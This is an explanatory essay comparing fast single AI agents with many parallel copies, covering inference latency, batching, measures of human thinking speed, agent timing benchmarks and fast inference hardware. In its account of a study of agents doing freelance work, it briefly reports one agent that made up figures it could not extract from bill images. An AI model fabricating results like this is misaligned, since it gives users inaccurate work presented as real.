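# Would human-level AI agents run faster than people, or only in greater numbers?

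## The choice between one fast agent and many copies

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. For example, it might write some code, run it, check the result and continue. Because an agent is software, anyone with enough chips can run several copies at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, counts copying among the main advantages of digital minds over biological ones, because a copy inherits the original's accumulated memory as well as its code. The report also lists speed as an advantage. More computing power can make the steps of a computation run faster or let more of them run at the same time.

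Suppose someone owns enough chips to run 100 copies of an agent, each about as able as a skilled person and thinking at about a person's speed. The owner could instead run fewer, faster copies, or at the extreme, a single copy on all the chips. Which should the owner choose, and does it matter?

One agent working 100 times as fast as a person and 100 copies working at human speed would take about the same time to answer 100 letters. The fast agent has the advantage on a mathematical proof in which every step needs the one before, because 99 of the copies would have little to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort remains in work done with AI, treats scientific discovery as closer to the proof. Agents can share out the routine part of science, such as running assays, screening compounds and analysing data. But the new insights that connect these stretches of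 routine work have to come one after another, since each depends on understanding the results of the last, and adding agents does not make them come sooner. By the paper's calculation, if a tenth of scientific labour is of this kind, no number of extra agents can speed up the whole by more than a factor of about ten. A faster agent could speed up this tenth as well, or at least the part of it that consists of thinking.

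### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. A common short word is usually one token, while a rare long one may be several. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, which are billions of fixed numbers. The weights are arranged in layers, often dozens of them, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Running the text through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and it usually produces one new token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass.

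Within each token, layer 40 has to wait for layer 39, and token 500 as a whole has to wait for token 499.

The chips must also fetch each layer's weights from memory before they can do that layer's arithmetic. A chip can load the next layer's weights while it computes with the current ones, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the time for a stage as either the time to move the data or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Once the weights have arrived, the chips can use them for many conversations almost as easily as for one, so operators group requests from many users into a batch and send them through the model together. Every conversation in the batch gets one new token per forward pass.

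Take a set of chips that serves 100 conversations, each at 50 tokens a second. The chips complete 50 forward passes a second, so each pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces 100 tokens, one for each conversation. Three different measures describe this arrangement:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time from the start to the end of one operation | 20 milliseconds per forward pass |
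| Serial speed | How fast one agent gets through a chain of thought in which each step needs the last | 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words |
| Throughput | Total work per second of all the copies together | 5,000 tokens a second |

The speed in the example is ordinary for a recent graphics chip. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives 24 milliseconds as the time an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip takes to read its whole main memory once. A system that had to do this for every token would produce about 42 tokens a second.

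If one of the 100 agents works on a problem that takes 100,000 tokens of sequential reasoning, it finishes in 33 minutes. If the owner buys ten times as many chips and runs ten times as many agents on them, total throughput rises to 50,000 tokens a second, but the problem still takes 33 minutes.

If the owner shuts down the other 99 conversations, the remaining agent speeds up somewhat, but it comes nowhere near the 5,000 tokens a second it would need to finish in 20 seconds. The chips still have to fetch all the weights for every pass, so most of their arithmetic capacity sits idle. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, the blogger mlechner compares a chip with a batch of one to a painter waiting for paint to dry. With a batch of 256, the chip is fully busy and each request costs little but takes longer. CLOVA (2025), the AI arm of the Korean internet company Naver, describes the same conflict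 from the service operator's side, where reserving resources for one user's latency makes other users wait.

An operator who wants much more speed than this has to change the set-up, mainly by splitting each layer's work across more chips, which raises the cost of each token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's figures, models this tradeoff. It searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing a model among chips to find the highest serial speed available at each cost per token.

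The tradeoff between speed and number of agents already appears in prices. In an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked the chip designer Reiner Pope why several coding agents had a fast mode that charged six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Pope answered that "the big effect is batch size". Prices need not follow costs, but if these did, chips that could run 100 agents at 50 tokens a second could run only about seven at 125, and total throughput would fall by five sixths. If total throughput stayed constant, the same chips could run 40 agents at the higher speed.

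### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished faster minds from larger groups of minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), which shaped much of the later argument about fast machine minds. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions of three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

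The owner of the chips is choosing between one fast agent and many slower copies. Quality stays fixed, because every copy is as clever as a skilled person. In practice, speed can affect quality a little, because a model that has time to reason for longer often gives better answers, but a slow copy can do just as much reasoning if it is left running for long enough.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Nobody has built such an emulation, and these extreme speeds are assumptions made for illustration.

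Elsewhere in the same book, Bostrom lists the advantages digital minds would have. The list, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, includes both fast serial processing and the ability to make copies until they "fill the available hardware base". Both belong there, but copies that fill the hardware leave none for making any one of them faster, and Bostrom's list doesn't include an estimate of how much of one advantage must be given up for the other. Recent statements often combine the two in the same way. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions, and who can also copy themselves and trade experiences.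 That may well be right about what physics permits, but it doesn't establish how much speed and how many copies a given set of chips could support.

If ten copies of an agent could be traded for one agent running ten times faster, the faster agent would be the better choice. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the reasons. A group needs a task that can be divided, loses more to communication, and finishes each part no sooner than one member would. In the post's example of searching the internet for one fact, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner. Ten people at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one person would, mostly because one of them may get lucky. The faster agent also matches the copies on work that divides easily. An agent that is 100 times faster can answer 100 letters one after another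 and finish at the same time as 100 copies.

The post concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. It offers one counterexample, that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but partly retracts it because one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Identical copies would also start out with less of that variety than a human group.

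An agent 100 times faster is comparable to 100 copies in total output, but the chips that run 100 copies can't instead run one agent 100 times faster. At the fast-mode prices above, the owner with 100 letters to answer would do far better with the copies. Each copy also needs to keep only its own letter in memory, while the single agent has to keep all 100 there or keep setting one aside to pick up the next.

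Human organisations give a rough idea of what greater numbers can and cannot do. *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies and governments tend to be slow relative to their members. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee responds no faster than one person can. The company may have made much better decisions than any individual could about where to post its staff and what to tell them, but those decisions took months or years. Copies of an AI agent might coordinate much better than people do, because they can share memories, and Bostrom thought that a "copy clan" with a common goal would avoid much of the infighting of human groups. That would make communication easier, but it would not shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

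Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so perhaps ten or more times faster. Enough copies of a human-level agent might match the experts' output, but whether they could also finish in a year depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

### Do faster chips make faster thinkers?

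One poster on the web forum LessWrong doubted that AI systems built like today's could reach speed superintelligence, the often-heard idea that a superintelligence could beat humanity by thinking a thousand or a million times faster. The poster's reason was that processors had stopped getting faster at serial work, which is done one step after another. A chip's clock rate, the number of elementary cycles it completes per second, reached 3 billion in 2002, and ten years later the fastest chip in production ran at 5.5 billion. Since then, added computing power has come mainly from doing more things at once. If thinking speed depends on serial processing, the poster reasoned, a distant successor such as "GPT-30" would not think much faster than GPT-3 did.

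The facts about clocks are right. The inference from them is shakier. At 50 tokens a second, a chip with a 3-billion-cycle clock goes through 60 million cycles for every token. A model does not need a faster clock to produce tokens faster, so long as something can be done about how those 60 million cycles go by, and most of them go on moving data around. One reply on the forum made a version of this point: the unit of thought for a language model is more like a forward pass than a processor operation. The same reply guessed that fairly ordinary improvements could bring hundreds or thousands of passes a second, before the overhead of communication between chips got in the way. (Comparisons of chip clocks with the firing rate of neurons run into the same trouble from the other side.)

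Much of the doubt about faster agents remains. Parallel hardware can run extra copies almost automatically, but making each copy faster takes effort and costs more. Developers can also use their new computing power to run larger models, which are slower. By Epoch AI's rough rule, a model of the standard design with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by 10 billion. They say that for each AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. They do not suggest that any one instance would think 10 billion times faster, and the trend doesn't imply it.

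The owner of the chips therefore needs to know how fast one agent can run, what limits its speed, how many copies must be given up for each gain in speed, and how much a single agent can hold in mind while it works. Some customers and laboratories already pay extra for speed, which gives some indication of its value to them. The hardest thing to determine is probably how much of the work has to happen in order, and how much of the time a faster agent would spend waiting for something slower.

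## Measuring how fast a model thinks against a person

Estimates of how fast AI systems are compared with a person range from ten million times faster to fifty times slower because they measure different things. Most of the calculations are correct, but only some of these measures matter to someone choosing between one fast agent and many copies.

### Clock rates and total arithmetic

A neuron typically fires between 1 and 100 times a second. A graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second, which is at least ten million times faster. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares more cautiously estimate that even if a machine needed 1,000 operations to do the work of one neural spike, it could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain.

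Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip does nothing useful in a single clock tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A forward pass runs hundreds of these multiplications in sequence, and Erdil estimates that it takes about 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks.

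The same goes for neurons, as one commenter pointed out, since nobody completes a thought in one firing. Another commenter took the 300 milliseconds a person needs to react to an event and subtracted the time signals spend travelling through the body, which left a little under 200 milliseconds for the brain. Comparing that with a forward pass reduces the machine's speed advantage from a factor of ten million to about ten. That figure isn't a reliable measure either, because a reaction and a token involve different amounts of thought.

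Erdil preferred to compare total arithmetic. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do, though the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. A forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so 10^15 operations a second would be enough to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

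But those 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second are throughput, the total across many conversations. Erdil estimates that a single conversation gets about 50 tokens a second. Counting arithmetic operations is a reasonable way to estimate how many agents a stock of chips could support, or to compare all the AI in the world with all the people, as Erdil went on to do. It is much less useful for estimating how long one agent would take on a long proof. One reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objected that more throughput doesn't straightforwardly speed up history, but that if thinkers ran 10 to 100 times faster, decades of work would fit into a year.

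Another reply challenged the figure for the brain's operations per second. Unlike a chip's figure, which counts the results it produces, the brain's is a guess about its internal workings, and some other process might reach the same thoughts with far less arithmetic.

The same commenter defended clock rates as a sign of how much faster the brain's computation could run on silicon. A desktop processor gives off something like 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, and chip designers can usually turn extra power into extra speed. If engineers could run the brain's computation on silicon, they could therefore make it much faster. That may well be right, and Erdil agreed that AI can think faster than people, though not ten million times faster. But the argument is about machines that might be built, and it doesn't give a speed for any agent that people can run now.

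### Words per minute

Language models write words, and people often think in them, so words per minute looks like a fairer comparison. A 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 put human thought at 380 words a minute. At 1.33 tokens per word, that is about 505 tokens a minute, or 8.4 a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is about 6 times as fast as a person. At 300 tokens a second it is 36 times as fast, and at 750, a speed that some paid services reach, it is 89 times as fast. By the same measure, GPT-4 was almost as fast as a person in April 2023, when it wrote about 370 words a minute.

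The figure of about 380 words a minute comes from Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990). Participants solved verbal problems silently while sensors recorded activity in their speech muscles, then reported the inner speech they had used for each solution. That speech was clipped, with a word or two standing for a whole step. Participants then expanded it into full statements of how they had solved the problem. Counted in those fuller statements, they had been thinking at more than 4,000 words a minute.

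It isn't obvious which of these figures to use, but models tend to reason in something closer to full sentences, which favours the larger one. At 4,200 words a minute, a person thinks at 93 tokens a second, so the model that generates 50 tokens a second is only about half as fast.

The larger figure is hard to take literally, though. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to make up sentences on the spot and time themselves, sometimes speaking aloud and sometimes saying the full sentences silently. The silent sentences were only slightly faster than speech, which usually runs at about 160 words a minute. Both results can be true, because the two studies measured different things. Netsell's participants said every word in their heads, while Korba's worked out later what their clipped words had stood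 for and probably never put most of it into words at the time, so the 4,000 is closer to a count of the words it takes to explain a thought.

The choice of human activity changes the answer a great deal:

| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Model at 50 tokens a second | Model at 300 | Model at 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 60 | 1.3 | 38 times as fast | 225 | 563 |
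| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 14 | 84 | 211 |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 45 | 113 |
| Clipped inner speech | 380 | 8.4 | 6 | 36 | 89 |
| Inner speech, expanded afterwards | 4,200 | 93 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

These ratios depend on the number of tokens per word. The 2023 forecast used 1.33 but described 1.5 or even 2 as probably more realistic. At 2, every ratio in the table would be a third lower.

Nedergaard and Lupyan describe adults whose experience of inner speech ranges from near constant to nonexistent. Those who reported little of it did worse on a test of verbal memory and found it harder to judge rhymes, but they switched between tasks just as well as the others. Words per minute is therefore a poor way to compare a person's thinking speed with a model's, since it would put someone with no inner speech at zero.

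The reading row in the table compares a person reading with a model writing, so it understates how much faster the model reads. Models read much faster than they write because they can process many tokens of existing text in one forward pass, but they write new text one token at a time. A person needs a little over four hours to read a 75,000-word book. A model at 50 tokens a second would need 33 minutes to write that much and a small fraction of that to read it. An agent's lead over a lawyer is therefore much bigger when it searches a pile of contracts for one clause than when it drafts a new contract.

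### Timing the whole task

Words per minute also leave out how many words a job takes. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, try approaches that fail, check the same result several times and discard most of what they write. Suppose a person solves a problem in ten minutes, thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 5,000 tokens in total. A model that writes 100,000 tokens on the same problem at 50 tokens a second takes 33 minutes, even though it produces tokens six times as fast. At that speed, the model is slower than the person whenever it needs more than about six times as many tokens. An agent also has to wait for its tools, for example while a web page loads or a program runs.

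In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed agents and people on the same 16 work tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three qualified freelancers did each task, and four agent set-ups did all 16: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models. On the tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

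Much of that lead probably comes from how the agents worked rather than how fast they thought. They wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, while the people mostly used ordinary software by hand. A short script can replace an hour of manual spreadsheet editing, however fast its author thinks.

The agents also did worse work. One couldn't extract the figures from images of bills, so it made some up. On a task to build a company's web page, two of the three freelancers made pages that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one for laptops only. Catching such problems also takes time. When the freelancers in the study used AI tools to automate parts of their own work, they became 17.7% slower, largely because of checking and debugging.

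But agents are slower than people when they have to use a screen the way people do. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 small jobs such as setting a slider, picking a date or filtering a table. A person needed 4.8 seconds on average. The fastest combination of model and screen format took 3.7 times as long, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. On a harder set of 912 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67.4 seconds per success, against 7.1 for the person. The human times are somewhat fast because they came from one annotator, who did each task twice and kept the shorter attempt. Two other annotators' times were close enough to the first's that this can't explain the gap.

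In the two screen formats that gave those agents labelled elements to click on, the typical successful run took no more steps than the person's. The fastest combination used one of these formats and was still nearly four times slower than the person. The extra time must have come mostly from slower steps, since the agent has to process a new screenshot and decide what to do before every click, while a practised person is already moving to the next one.

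Extra steps also slow agents down on longer jobs. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that calls to the language model caused most of the delay in the computer-use agents they timed. They also compared the steps taken by 16 agents with those a person had worked out for the same tasks, and the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. A faster model would reduce the delay, as would one that needed fewer attempts.

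Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the widest gap in *OSExpert*. On 113 tasks in professional software, including image editing and data visualisation, agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. The comparison is hard on the agents, because the experts had practised the tasks beforehand and the agents' times included failed attempts. On the long tasks, existing agents succeeded about one time in ten at best. Liu and colleagues then built an agent that explores each program in advance, plans the whole task in one go and stops early on things it has learned it can't do. They report that it closed about 80% of the time gap. Most of this improvement comes from cutting wasted work, which a tokens-per-second figure would not show.

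Businesses that use agents have a looser standard. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), practitioners said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than assigning the job to someone on the team. That is partly because the team may be short of staff and the job may not be anyone's main responsibility. Much of the human time is presumably spent waiting for someone to start, so the comparison is a poor measure of how fast the agent thinks, though it is a good measure of what a business gains from using one. Builders of voice agents, however, named latency as their top challenge, because their systems have to keep up with a conversation.

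### Is AI faster at everything it can do?

One commenter on Erdil's post argued that these yardsticks were unnecessary because AI had done every task people got it to do far faster than a person. The commenter pointed to computers that could do only arithmetic but did it much faster than people, and to programs that generate text and pictures much faster than writers and artists.

Erdil first replied that "far, far faster" lumps together very different numbers. A computer multiplies large numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. A model generating 50 tokens a second is about 20 times faster than a fast typist, assuming more tokens per word than in the table above. Narrow systems tend to have the largest leads, and the leads shrink as the work gets harder and more general. GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5, but Erdil would say that GPT-4 thought faster on any difficult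 problem.

Erdil also gave a counterexample from chess. In 1997, a program on an ordinary computer could match the best humans only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think. Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, needed a supercomputer to play that well in the same time as a human. Nobody described the programs on ordinary computers as superhuman but slow. People say that AI can do a task once it beats the experts under normal conditions, which include a time limit, so on Erdil's view the claim is true more or less by definition.

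Another commenter disputed the chess history. When both sides had more time, as in postal games, human experts improved more than programs did because they were better at picking which moves to study. A home computer of the period also had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory, and extra time helps little once that is full. The point about human experts is fair when both sides have equal time, but Erdil gave the extra time only to the programs. Whether they would have reached the top with enough time is less certain than he made it sound.

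The newer timing studies are a better counterexample than chess. In Guan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of the 2,910 screen tasks with a full set of browser tools. AI can surely do these tasks, but no combination of model and format did them as fast as a person.

Erdil thought one version of the claim had some truth in it. The computing power a program needs to match the best people at a task tends to fall steeply, so the program may go from much slower than people to much faster in a short time. Another participant struggled to think of any task that machines had done well but slowly for a couple of decades without becoming much faster than people at it. The same participant noted that, until fairly recently, this speedup was almost guaranteed because processors improved by several orders of magnitude over such a period and programs sped up with them.

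Agents that have only just reached human level at a kind of work may well be in the slow phase. Developers often get a model's first successes at a hard task by letting it search, retry and reason at length. One commenter expected future AIs that rely on search to be slower than people on hard problems but faster on easy ones. Such an agent could write at 36 times the speed of human thought and still take longer than a person to finish a hard task.

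## What limits the speed of a single agent

An agent's speed depends on how long each token takes, as well as how many it writes. In ordinary service, a large model takes roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, writes 78 tokens a second, or one every 13 milliseconds, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. On the fastest machines of 2026, some much smaller models take less than a third of a millisecond per token.

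### The path of one token

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. To run it quickly, an operator splits every layer across several chips. Each layer needs four matrix multiplications, one after another. One prepares a query for looking things up in the earlier text, one processes what the lookup returns, and two transform the result. Each chip holds only a slice of the weights, so after a multiplication it has only part of the answer. The chips must exchange their parts and add them up before the next multiplication can start. Every token therefore takes 320 multiplications and about as many exchanges.

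Erdil divides the time for all this into four parts. Arithmetic time is how long the chips spend multiplying and adding. Memory time is how long they take to fetch the weights. Network transfer time is the amount of data the chips exchange divided by the capacity of the links. Fixed latency is the time an operation takes however little data it handles, for example to start a program on the chip or set up an exchange. On a server with eight H100 chips, one of Nvidia's standard exchange methods takes 30 microseconds (millionths of a second) to combine even a single byte. Using it 320 times per token would add nearly 10 milliseconds of fixed latency to each token.

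Erdil concludes that network latency is the critical bottleneck for fast models. He estimates that network bandwidth, which people discuss more often, dominates only when each exchange involves more than about 10 megabytes. That would take a batch of 500 or more conversations per chip, far more than anyone would use for fast service.

Memory bandwidth also limits speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. A model that fills the chip can't run a forward pass faster than that. Splitting a model across more chips reduces this time because each chip has less to read. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes. Spread over 26 chips, that is 5.4 gigabytes each, which a chip can read in 1.6 milliseconds.

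But more chips also make each exchange slower. Erdil has a simplified formula for this:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + size of weights / (chips × memory bandwidth)

The first term is the time for exchanges and the second is the time to read the weights. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, it gives these results:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
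| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The agent runs fastest on 26 chips. Using 100 would cost almost four times as much and make the agent slower. The formula overestimates the speed because it leaves out most of the set-up time. Erdil's full model includes that time and gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, even with the weights stored in half the space.

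Speed therefore falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights and rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Erdil checks the rule about size against timings of three of Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. The largest model had 68 times as many weights as the smallest and took 8 times as long, which is close to the square root of 68.

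Better memory makes agents only modestly faster, because maximum speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth raises speed by about 26%, and it takes eight times the bandwidth to make an agent twice as fast. By Erdil's estimates, the maximum for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of about 45% over two generations of chips.

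Extra layers also slow a model down more than extra width does, because each layer adds another round of exchanges between chips. Google's PaLM models run the two halves of each layer in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges. By the simplified formula, this would make a large model up to about 60% faster.

### Two estimates of the minimum time

Before there was a detailed model of the costs, rough estimates of the time for one forward pass differed by a factor of almost 30. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimated 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second, for a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications in sequence per layer, allowing 100 microseconds for each of the 200 multiplications. A 2022 estimate for a large cluster of A100s was 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens a second, assuming 160 multiplications at 4 to 5 microseconds each.

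Most of the difference comes from how much of their arithmetic capacity the chips have to use. An A100 needs about 100 microseconds for a matrix multiplication big enough to use most of its capacity, but it can do a tiny one in about 4.5 microseconds. If Erdil had used that lower figure, his 200 multiplications would have taken 0.9 milliseconds. The 2022 estimate made its multiplications that small by splitting each matrix into blocks spread over between 512 and 2,048 chips.

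It also assumed that the exchanges between all those chips would add only a microsecond or two each, which now looks far too low. Erdil's later formula for exchange times, based on figures in Nvidia's software, gives about 39 microseconds in a cluster of 512 chips. At that rate, 160 exchanges would take more than 6 milliseconds. Erdil notes that without such delays, an operator could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely.

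The figure of 50 tokens a second was about right for the speed customers got in 2024. The 2022 estimate of 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens a second, has held up better as a limit on how fast a language model can run. Several models now run faster than that, though not on the thousand A100s the estimate assumed. Engineers reached these speeds mostly by reducing delays that the estimate had left out.

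### Faster software on ordinary chips

Some of the delay comes from software. A graphics chip normally runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. Each has to start up, wait for the previous one to finish completely, load its data and shut down. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect on a model with about 1.2 billion weights. An H100 chip has enough memory bandwidth to read all of those weights 1,350 times a second, but the two popular programs they tested for running the model used at most half of that bandwidth.

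Spector and colleagues merged about a hundred kernels into one, which starts fetching the next weights while the previous step is still finishing. The forward pass then took less than a millisecond on an H100 and about 600 microseconds on a newer B200. The B200 spent only 30 of those microseconds waiting for weights. It spent 200 on calculation and 250 on storing and reloading the tiny intermediate results that each step has to wait for from the previous one.

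The same approach works on large models. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, tested a program called TileRT on GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights. Such a model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the chips have far less to read. On eight B200s, TileRT reached 494 tokens a second, against 136 for the best conventional software with weights stored at the same precision. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the speed could reach about 1,500. Part of the remaining gap will be hard to close with better graphics chips, because each generation doubles or triples memory bandwidth but hasn't shortened the delay before the data starts to arrive.

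TileRT gets this speed by serving one request at a time, so a single user takes up eight expensive chips. Engineers also have to plan the program in detail for each model, and TileRT supports only a handful of models. Still, Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for fast versions of their models, without having to buy special hardware.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

An operator can also get more than one token out of each forward pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This works because a model can process existing text in parallel, even though it has to write new text in order.

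The check compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each guessed token. If the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's, the program keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses, draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution and resumes guessing from there. The correction ensures that the finished text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

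Suppose the large model needs 10 milliseconds for a pass, the small one needs 1, and each guess has an 80% chance of acceptance. With five guesses per round, Erdil's formula gives an average of (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens. A round takes 15 milliseconds, so each token takes about 4.5 milliseconds instead of 10. Each additional guess adds less, and even unlimited guesses would yield an average of only five tokens per round. In tests with Llama models, Erdil found acceptance rates between 70% and 90%. His model predicts that speculation roughly doubles the speed of the largest Llama, with 405 billion weights, at about the same cost per token.

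Using a small model to guess upcoming text requires extra arithmetic, some of it wasted on rejected guesses, but hardware serving a model at high speed usually has arithmetic capacity to spare. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. An agent writing routine code probably benefits more than one working through an unfamiliar argument, where the small model would often guess wrong.

Diffusion language models don't have to generate tokens one after another. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes a system that refines several blocks of text at once, which Inception compares to an editor revising a whole draft. Its successor, Mercury 2.5, writes 1,107 tokens a second on widely available Nvidia chips, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (2026). Inception considers the newer model comparable in quality to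 small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and believes it is the largest diffusion language model anyone has trained.

A diffusion model's 1,107 tokens a second could overstate how fast it works through a chain of thought, because tokens written in the same pass can't each build on the finished version of the one before. If an argument needs 1,000 steps in strict order, the model may have to go through more rounds of refinement or do more of the reasoning inside each round. Speculative decoding doesn't have this problem, because the large model checks every token against all the text before it.

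### Keeping the weights on the chip

Graphics chips keep most of their data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras and Groq, two companies that design chips for running language models fast, put the memory on the processor itself. Cerebras makes a single chip, about the size of a dinner plate, out of a whole silicon wafer. Shan and colleagues report that the version in its CS-3 system holds 44 gigabytes and reads 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100.

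Memory bandwidth explains only part of a chip's speed. Earlier Groq chips had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but Erdil found that the fastest service on Groq chips was only two to three times as fast as the fastest on Nvidia chips, as the cube-root rule would predict.

The latest Groq system, which Nvidia now sells, is also designed to reduce the delay when chips exchange data. In an ordinary network, chips have to determine which link to use and which message goes first. Nvidia avoids this by scheduling every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so a chip can send a small piece of a result as soon as it is ready. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, timed this system at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. Each token took about 290 microseconds. At the rated bandwidth, the system's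 256 chips could read all the weights in less than 2 microseconds, so almost all the time must have been spent on something other than reading weights.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that the 3,431 figure comes from a private system that Nvidia set up before release, while the rival figures come from services open to the public. A public service with many customers might well run slower.

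On-chip memory takes up a lot of room. Each of these Groq chips holds half a gigabyte, so a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, less than two H100s hold. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model would fill eight such racks or 23 Cerebras wafers, and the text it is working on would need more memory still. Gear Live reports that logic and memory already use all of a Cerebras wafer's area, so more memory would mean fewer processing cores.

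Taalas, a start-up that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, goes further and builds the weights into the circuits. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, by Taalas's own measurement. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory, but it can never run another model. Taalas takes about two months to complete a new chip design, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). To fit the model on the chip, Taalas stored the weights at very low precision, 3 to 6 bits each. This clearly hurts quality, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor.

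One large chip can hold 8 billion weights. The next version is meant to hold about 20 billion, and a leading model would need a set of different chips. ServeTheHome raises the possibility of having to make and test ten of them, or dozens.

### Speeds measured in 2026

Model size matters in any comparison of these machines, as do the conditions of the test:

| Model | Total weights | Hardware | Tokens a second | Source |
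|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas, hard-wired | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3, private system | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, via Nvidia |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Cerebras | 1,851 | Artificial Analysis, via Cerebras (2026) |
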